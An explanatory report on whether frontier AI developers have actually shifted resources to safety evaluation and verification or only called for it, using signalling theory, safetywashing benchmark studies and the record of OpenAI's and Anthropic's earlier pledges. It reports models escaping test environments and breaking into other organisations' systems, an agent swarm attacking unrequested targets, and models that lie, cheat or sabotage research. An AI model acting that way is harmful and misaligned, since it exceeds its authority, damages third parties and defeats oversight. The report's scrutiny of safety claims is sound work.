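# Have AI companies shifted effort to safety verification and evaluation, or only called for it?

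## What have the heads of AI companies called for?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. During 2026, several heads of these companies began saying publicly that AI was growing more capable faster than anyone was learning to control it. They asked for more testing of AI models, outside checks on their own companies, and slower development.

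Requests like these are easy to make. A company that means them can also move computing power, staff and money from making models more capable to making them safe, and it needs nobody's permission for most of that. Budgets are better evidence than speeches of whether the companies have done so, but this report covers the speeches first because they determine what the companies would need to have done.

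### Safety work, evaluation and verification

Safety work is research and engineering meant mainly to make AI systems safe or to find out whether they are, while capabilities work is meant mainly to make models more capable. Companies draw the line between the two in different places, and some work is hard to classify.

Some AI research serves more than one purpose, so any company's figure for "safety" depends somewhat on how it classifies that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor managed alone and what the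 strong model could do when it learned from correct answers. The agents closed 97%, in 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Favaro and Clark report the result as evidence that Claude can do research, so the $18,000 could reasonably be counted as spending on either safety or capabilities. A more common example is training a model to follow its user's instructions reliably, which makes it both safer and easier to sell.

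Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards. Verification means that someone other than the party making a claim checks whether it is true. For example, OpenAI would be doing an evaluation if it tested its own model for hacking ability. If an outside body repeated the test and got the same answer, that would partly verify OpenAI's claim.

In the appeals of 2026, "verification" refers to at least three different jobs, one of which is checking models. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can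 ground an aircraft.

Even a good model test reveals little about how a company behaves between tests, including whether it trains, guards and monitors its models as it says it does and reports what goes wrong. Checking these practices requires people who can see inside the company. Alexander Meinke, head of research at the safety firm Apollo Research, told NPR that everyone currently relies on developers to investigate their own incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers had done neither (WYSO, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

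The hardest job is checking that rival companies or states keep an agreement to slow down. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many innocent uses, and that whoever secretly continues while the others stop could take the lead. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, makes the same point with the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training the next model looks like one answering customers' questions. A developer could hire more testers or let inspectors in next week, but it cannot buy a finished solution to this problem, though it can pay for research on it.

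### June: AI that builds AI

The first development behind these appeals was AI's growing role in AI research, although humans still chose which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark add that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also asks each new model to do the same exercise, making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude achieved about a 3x speedup in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

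Anthropic reported these numbers about itself, but the worry behind them holds even if they are off by a fair amount. If AI systems come to design their own successors, known in the field as recursive self-improvement, the supply of computing power will set the pace of progress, and people will have less and less time to check each new model.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and wrote that Anthropic expected to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They conceded that one company could pause alone immediately, but said this would mostly change which company was in front. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counts their proposal as the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

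### July: the incidents and the employees' statement

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

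Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had until then been a leading advocate of faster AI development. He said that the breach had made OpenAI pause its own model training, and that the industry might have to limit its pace while society adjusted.

On July 28, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy of the list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, saved that evening has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The statement's own site later showed 1,171, and by early August Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was quoting 1,324. Of the first 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's, Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz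 (thezvi), reprints a tally in which the signatories make up 9.8% of the staff LinkedIn lists for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The list therefore includes well-known names but only a small share of these companies' staff, though many of those staff work in sales or support and may never have considered signing.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They left open whether anyone should use those tools. Many headlines suggested a stronger request, and Gold reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that they had urged Washington to slow AI down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, OpenAI with the qualification that the need to pace would arise "at some point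 in the future".

The modest wording let people with very different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on slowing it. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Their colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not expand too far. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might well do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking (both views appear in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before any government stepped in.

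Schulman's comment is the awkward one for the employers because it asks them to do something. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of the industry, objected that the statement was too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of destroying civilisation, somebody would close the bridge.

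### September: a resignation and two chief executives

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had signed the July statement and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He called for the companies to coordinate and suggested that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

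The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed publicly that many researchers at both companies think AI could kill everyone, and put the risk within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon's complaint that the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety is partly about where effort goes. Coxon had done capabilities work at both companies, which gave a good view of the race but perhaps a less complete view of the safety effort.

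Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and this could outpace anyone's ability to understand the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

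Neither reason shows that slowing down would help, but Amodei argues that it now could. When an open letter proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models lie, cheat and hack well enough to be worth studying, so spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing in this sense lets training continue but slows the growth of capabilities so that safety measures can keep up.

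Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors conflict with antitrust law. Democracies would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the possible deals Amodei outlined for this last step: first a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, and finally a "speed limit" on self-improving AI.

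Altman replied on X the same day. The Tribune's *Can't let egos get in the way* (2026) reports that he agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and wrote "we will do the same" about the evaluators. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), published in Fortune, describes an interview he gave the day before his reply. In it, he said he did not think the industry could push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and on understanding what models are doing. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

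Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's plan within two days (Hassabis had already called for an international standards body). President Trump, whose government would have to arrange much of the rest, called the fear of AI a "hoax".

### Who would have to act

Most of these appeals are for others to act. The July statement is addressed to the US government, as are Amodei's June proposals and the principles for legislation he added in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A chief executive can sincerely hold such views for years without changing the company's budget. Appeals to the industry, such as common limits on progress or the pact Altman hinted at, would bind a company only once its rivals had also agreed.

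Both men promised evaluators access at their own companies, which requires a company to give up some secrecy but little computing power. Amodei added that Anthropic meant this as part of a push to "redouble efforts on our safety and alignment work". That is a promise about resources, but it doesn't include a figure. Amodei does write that Anthropic has always put a "substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, but he doesn't state the fraction, so it is hard to check whether Anthropic has redoubled those efforts.

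The companies usually argue that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but whoever slows alone loses. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one against moving people and chips to safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the developers are underinvesting in safety so badly that shifting resources would serve their own interests, even if capabilities slipped a little. That is open to doubt, because researchers and chips are scarce and moving them takes them away from other work. But each developer can still choose how many to move without a treaty.

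Amodei's case for pacing also depends on such a move, because extra time reduces the risk only if the companies use it for safety work. Has a larger share of their computing power, people and money gone to that work than would have gone there anyway?

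## How can an outsider tell a shift of resources from a public signal?

Outsiders cannot see an AI company's budget, so they have to infer it from the company's statements, its public actions and the few figures it publishes. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s, mostly in other settings, such as job applications. Sociologists have studied why organisations so often fail to follow their own rules.

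### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is free, nobody can check it, and the two sides want somewhat different things. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender can still convey some information, but only coarsely, in effect by dividing the range of possible facts into intervals and revealing only which one contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

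To see why, suppose a company devotes between 0 and 20% of its research compute (the computing power it uses to develop models) to safety work, and the public considers every figure in that range equally likely. The company knows the figure and wants the public to overestimate it by 2 percentage points. Exact announcements cannot work, because if the public believed them, a company at 7% would say 9%, and the public would soon learn to subtract the extra 2 points.

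With these numbers, only two messages can work, roughly "a little" for anything below 6% and "a lot" for anything above. The public then guesses the middle of the range, which is 3% for "a little" and 13% for "a lot". A company at exactly 6% would like a guess of 8%, which is 5 points from either guess, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Companies below 6% do better with the first message and companies above it with the second, so no company has a reason to lie. But the public can't tell 7% from 19%. If the company wanted an overestimate of only 1 point, three messages would work. At 5 points or more, the public would learn nothing from any message. It would also learn nothing from a company that wants to look as safe as possible, since that company would always say "a lot".

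Amodei has said that Anthropic puts a "substantial fraction" of its efforts into addressing risks. That is about as vague as this model predicts, but ordinary commercial secrecy could also explain the vagueness.

Economic models of communication range from those in which lying has no consequences to those in which the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where lying is possible but has consequences for the liar. Much of what AI companies publish falls into this middle group. If a company publishes a false percentage, many of its employees might know it is false, whereas nobody can prove an adjective wrong. An exact figure therefore deserves more weight than an adjective, even before anyone audits it.

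### Acts that cost something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education doesn't raise their output, but each unit costs weaker applicants 1 and stronger ones 0.5, in money and effort. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a weaker applicant would end up with only 0.5 after getting the education, so they skip it and take 1. A stronger applicant ends up with 1.25, so they get the education. The employer can therefore sort applicants correctly with this threshold, or any other between 1 and 2.

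The sorting works only because education is harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, an expensive act is good evidence of a company's sincerity only if it is a greater sacrifice for an insincere company than for a sincere one. Delaying a model by six weeks loses revenue whatever the company's motives. The delay is good evidence if a sincere company values what it can fix in those weeks and an insincere one would rather have the sales. It is much weaker evidence if the model had bugs to fix anyway, or if the good press is worth more than the lost revenue.

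In Spence's example, education does nothing except reveal which group a person belongs to. When the two groups are equally large, everyone would be better off if nobody signalled, because the employer would pay them all 1.5. Similarly, a company could prove its sincerity with an expensive act that does nothing for safety.

Spence also assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The heads of AI companies address the same public every few weeks, so people can use their record to judge how much to trust them, provided somebody keeps track of it.

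A hypothetical example shows why an outsider can learn more from a company's acts than from its speeches. Call a company sincere if it would move resources to safety even to its own disadvantage, and suppose there are 100 sincere companies and 100 insincere ones, so a given company is equally likely to be either. If 90 of each would give a speech about the dangers of AI, half of the companies that give it are sincere, and a listener has learned nothing about which ones are. But if 60 of the sincere companies and 20 of the insincere ones would take some act that puts them at a disadvantage, then 60 of the 80 companies that take it are sincere, and the probability rises to 75%. The general rule, due to Bayes, is to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two rates, which is three here. Inaction is also evidence, since only 40 of the 120 companies that don't take the act are sincere, or 33%.

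A second act with the same rates would triple the odds again and raise the probability to 90%, but only if the two acts are independent. If a company lets evaluators in and delays a model for the same reason, such as fear of a bill in Congress, the second act adds little evidence to the first. The starting probability matters too, since someone who began at 20% would reach only 43% after one such act.

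The least certain number is the 20%, the share of insincere companies that would take the act. If that share were 40%, the probability would rise only to 60%. Two people can agree on everything a company did and still disagree on what it proves, because they have different ideas of what an insincere company would have done. Nobody can measure that share, and all the rates here are invented.

### Formal policy and daily practice

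Even a sincere chief executive may not change much, because an organisation can adopt a policy and carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's daily work from its formal structure, meaning its chart of offices, posts and programmes, and the goals and policies that link them. They argued that many organisations build this structure because society expects it, whereas the usual explanation was that they build it to coordinate complicated work. A company with a personnel department or a research unit looks modern and responsible, which brings it support and resources whether or not the unit achieves anything. They gave safety and pollution as examples of issues that lead organisations to add matching programmes and professions.

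The structure that organisations are expected to have often gets in the way of efficient work, so they leave a gap between that structure and what they actually do. People break rules, decisions aren't carried out, and evaluation becomes too vague to coordinate anything. Members trust each other's good faith where one might expect inspection, and all of this can happen without anyone lying.

By this account, a safety department, a published safety policy or a board committee is weak evidence that an AI company has shifted resources to safety. The company's daily work is better evidence, including what its chips were used for, how its researchers spent their time, and whether the people with the power to stop a release ever used it. Formal policies still have some value because staff and journalists can hold a company to them, and publicly dropping one is embarrassing.

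### The sum and the share

A company reallocates resources to safety when it gives safety work a larger share of them than it otherwise would have. Suppose its research compute grows from 100 units to 300, and the amount used for safety work grows from 6 to 15. The company can truthfully announce that its safety effort has more than doubled, even though safety's share has fallen from 6% to 5%. Keeping the share at 6% would have taken 12 of the 200 new units, and safety work got 9.

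Whether a company's total spending on safety or the share of its budget matters more depends on the problem. The total matters more for problems that take a certain amount of work, however much the company spends on other things. For example, finding a method to detect that a model is hiding its abilities takes a certain number of experiments, and other companies can use the method once someone finds it. A large company that spends a low share of its budget on safety may therefore contribute more to solving such problems than a small one that spends a high share.

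The need for other kinds of safety work grows with everything else the company does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's AI research needs and how much it gets. When AI systems do research, they work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions for someone to review. If the need for review triples along with research compute, a company that does two and a half times as much safety work still falls further behind. Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to speed up with AI than capabilities research, because progress in it is harder to measure. For this kind of work, safety's share of resources is a better guide than the absolute amount. The share is also better evidence of priorities, because nearly everything grows at a company that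 is tripling in size.

Shares can mislead too. Safety's share of compute rises if a late shipment of chips makes the company postpone a training run, even though nobody has done any more safety work. The share also depends on what total is used. If the company in the example used another 300 units to serve customers, its 15 units of safety work would be 5% of research compute but 2.5% of all compute. The compute figures Anthropic has released therefore mean little unless the reader knows what they are a share of.

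The last part of the definition, "compared with what it would otherwise have been", is the hardest to apply. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on safety verification and evaluation. Growth would have reduced that share to 4%, but managers kept it at 5%. By this definition they have reallocated resources, but nobody outside the company could tell. In practice, an outsider has to use the company's earlier share as the baseline and allow for known causes of change, such as a new law that requires testing.

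A company can slow down without reallocating resources in this sense. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded to the July employees' statement with a report that proposes a definition of "pacing". Under this definition, once automated AI research crossed some threshold of risk, policy would encourage companies to move resources out of the riskiest activities. Companies could move them to research that makes further automation safer, or to spreading existing AI more widely by serving customers and building applications. A company that did only the second would still meet the definition.

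### What counts as safety work

The numerator is open to dispute too, because much safety work also makes a model more capable or easier to sell. Protecting a model's files from theft keeps them from both criminals and competitors. A monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's database is a safety measure, but any sensible vendor would build one. Such work may reduce danger as much as any other safety work, but it is poor evidence of a shift because the company would have done it anyway to sell its product.

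Companies can also change the figure by relabelling work. If a team that makes models follow instructions moves from the product department to the safety department, the safety share rises even though nobody's work has changed. A partial remedy is to calculate the share twice, first counting only work with no obvious product use and then counting everything that plausibly helps safety. If 5 of the company's 15 units had no obvious product use, the safety share of its research compute would be between 1.7% and 5%. A rise in both figures would be hard to explain by relabelling alone.

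Outsiders can't always infer from better scores on safety tests that somebody worked on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this inference and found that it fails for many tests. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are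 identical, zero means they are unrelated and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general-ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
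| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

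Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked general ability. Most of these also tracked the computing power used in training, so a company could raise its "safety" scores just by building a bigger model. The benchmarks in the bottom rows are more useful to an outsider because more capable models tended to do worse on them, flattering users more and knowing more about weapons. If a developer's newer, stronger model does better on those tests, the developer has probably taken deliberate steps to improve the results.

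The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The models' calibration had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy when measured by the Brier score, a common metric, but 20.1% when measured by root mean square calibration error. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model scores better even if it is no better calibrated.

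Ren and colleagues list public relations among the causes of safetywashing and write that it is most pronounced under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, but they didn't measure that. They give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported scores on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety metric. That part has a correlation of 76.8% with general ability, and the test's makers had included it only for comparison.

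A high correlation does not prove that safety work was fake, because the companies with the most capable models may also train them hardest for safety. But the score cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Later tests of the safety benchmarks

Some researchers responded by building better tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Safetywashing*, separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

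Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked the original finding on more models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label. This largely supports the 2024 result, and the findings held for models from before and after October 2024. They also found that BBQ's accuracy score resembles a reasoning test more than a bias test. That score is often the only bias result companies report with a new model.

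Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which annoys customers. A developer that accepts this trade-off is giving up some customer satisfaction for safety, unless it is mainly worried about lawsuits. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree more than benchmarks described as measuring the same thing. A company can therefore influence its results to some extent if it can choose its benchmarks.

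*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models and fell as the researchers added more, up to 20. This drop is a reason to be cautious about any correlation from a couple of dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*. Wang and colleagues also calculated that a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge, higher than five of the 21 real models they compared.

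Even a safety benchmark whose scores are independent of a model's general capability covers only the risks its makers thought of. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only known risks defined in advance, 79% rely on pass or fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Rising scores on such tests would be weak evidence that another incident like July's break-in at Hugging Face had become less likely.

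### What companies could disclose

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for figures on the resources a company puts into safety. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, mainly to track how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. A few of these come close to measuring safety effort, though they were not designed for that.

The most useful metric is a count of researchers by team, with trust and safety separate from pretraining, for example. Companies already have these records, and outsiders can estimate some of the numbers from LinkedIn. The count would show a shift of people, subject to the labelling problem. Another metric is how researchers spend their time, as logged by software. The proposed categories include reviewing what AI systems have produced, so the logs would capture some oversight, but the categories do not separate safety experiments from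 capabilities experiments.

The compute metric in its current form would reveal little about safety work. It divides a company's computing power among pretraining, later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, AI used inside the company and service to customers. The evaluation category includes tests of how well a model codes, and there is no category for safety, so most safety research would be counted under "experiments". Chan and colleagues suggest software that automatically labels the jobs on a company's computers, which could presumably label safety work too. They rate this information as highly sensitive, and many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

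Several of the other metrics measure results. Companies could plant sabotage in a controlled experiment and report how much of it their monitoring catches, or count the real cases in which AI systems tried to subvert research. They could also survey staff to compare how much AI speeds up safety teams and other teams. These metrics would help outsiders judge whether safety is keeping pace, but a company could do well or badly on them without moving any resources. Outsiders could learn nothing about safety effort from the proportion of research spending that goes to computing.

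Chan and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the data companies collect about themselves, and they suggest that independent bodies corroborate the data or gather it themselves. For the most sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but outsiders could not use them to tell which companies had shifted resources.

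The first of IFP's 23 recommendations is that frontier developers publicly share information about trends and risks in automated AI research. That information would show safety effort only if developers broke it down by purpose. IFP also wants Congress to require transparency about risk management, incidents and the intended behaviour of models, and to protect whistleblowers. These rules wouldn't necessarily reveal budgets, but protecting whistleblowers would make it riskier for a company to publish a false figure. Other recommendations concern verification technology, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. If someone builds it, outsiders might be able to check a company's compute figures by technical means instead of relying on access and trust, as they do now.

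### Five tests

Five questions follow for any claim that a company has moved effort into safety. They apply to Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

1. Does the share rise from a stated baseline? This takes a figure from before and a figure from after, with the same denominator and the same definition of safety work. "We doubled our safety team" fails unless the company also says how much everything else grew.

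2. Does the act cost something? The cost can be revenue, chips, staff time or secrecy, and it should be one that a company interested only in its image would not think worth paying.

3. Can outsiders check it? At the weak end, a company publishes a figure that its employees could contradict. At the strong end, an independent body sees the underlying records and can publish what it finds without the company's approval.

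4. Does it last under competition? A promise is easy to keep while a company is ahead or short of chips. The informative moment comes when a rival releases a better model, so a commitment made in September 2026 has had little time to pass this test.

5. Would the company have done the work for product reasons anyway? It helps to ask who would pay for it. Business customers will pay for a model that resists manipulation. It is harder to find a buyer for a study of whether a model would sabotage the training of its successor, at least until a model does it to a customer.

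## What became of the companies' earlier safety pledges?

Nobody can yet know whether the companies will keep their September 2026 promises when a rival has a better model, but their older promises have been in place long enough to be tested that way. In 2023 OpenAI pledged part of its computing power to safety research, Anthropic pledged to hold back its models if its safeguards fell behind, and both joined other companies in making a list of promises to the White House. A company can behave better or worse than it used to, but there is little other evidence for judging how far to trust a new pledge.

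### OpenAI's 20%

In the July 2023 blog post *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the post and would lead the team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

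The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work. He formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's long-term safety staff had left.

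In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets. According to these people, the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests, even though it had far less compute than promised. The team did publish research on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic's agents worked on in 2026, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

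All six sources were anonymous and may have been biased, since people who lose a fight over budgets usually think they deserved more. But they agreed on the main point, Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, which would mean the pledge depended partly on Sutskever's standing inside the company. The sixth said the team had been short of chips from the start, in which case the pledge may never have affected the budget. Either way, OpenAI didn't allocate chips day to day as it had announced, much as Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations would predict.

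OpenAI said it had folded the closed team's researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this defence but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may well have more influence when they work alongside the people building the models. But the change made the pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single team whose compute anyone could add up.

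Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes. They described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about controlling later ones. In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to meet the 20% pledge or, if it did not plan to meet it, what percentage it was dedicating to safety research, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold its promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. This answer did not require OpenAI to give a percentage, because the senators had asked for one only if the company did not plan to meet the pledge.

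Altman restated the pledge the next day in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, saying the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement did say that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but it reserved the compute for one problem, the alignment of superintelligent systems. It also described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If that existing work counted towards the 20%, OpenAI could get closer to its target without running any more experiments on superintelligence.

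### Why nobody could check the 20%

The pledge gave a number and a time period, which made it more specific than most safety promises, but it lacked almost everything else an outsider would need to check whether it was kept.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much compute it had secured by July 2023, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. One of Kahn's sources said the team never found out whether 20% over four years meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

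These readings differ by a factor of four. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 amounted to 100 units a year. Over four years, safety would get 80 units at 20% a year, or 20 units at 5% a year. Now suppose that OpenAI's total compute tripled each year, from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth, for a total of 4,000. Safety's share of that total would be 2% on the first reading and 0.5% on the second. The tripling is hypothetical, but OpenAI did keep growing, and any fast growth would shrink safety's share because the pledge was a percentage of a fixed amount.

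Many people thought OpenAI had promised much more. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The senators asked about 20% of its computing resources. OpenAI therefore got credit for a promise several times larger than the one it had made. Altman's 2024 post did not correct this impression, because it left out the 2023 baseline.

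The pledge's four years end in July 2027. Until then, OpenAI can say that most of the compute is still to come, so nobody can prove that it has broken the pledge's literal terms. There is much better evidence that it gave far too few resources to the team the pledge was meant to support.

### Anthropic's promise to hold back

Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards ready if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in some specified way, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The policy was fairly detailed about ASL-2 and ASL-3 but mostly left ASL-4 and above for later.

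In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Anthropic's promise to wait if its safeguards weren't ready in time: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

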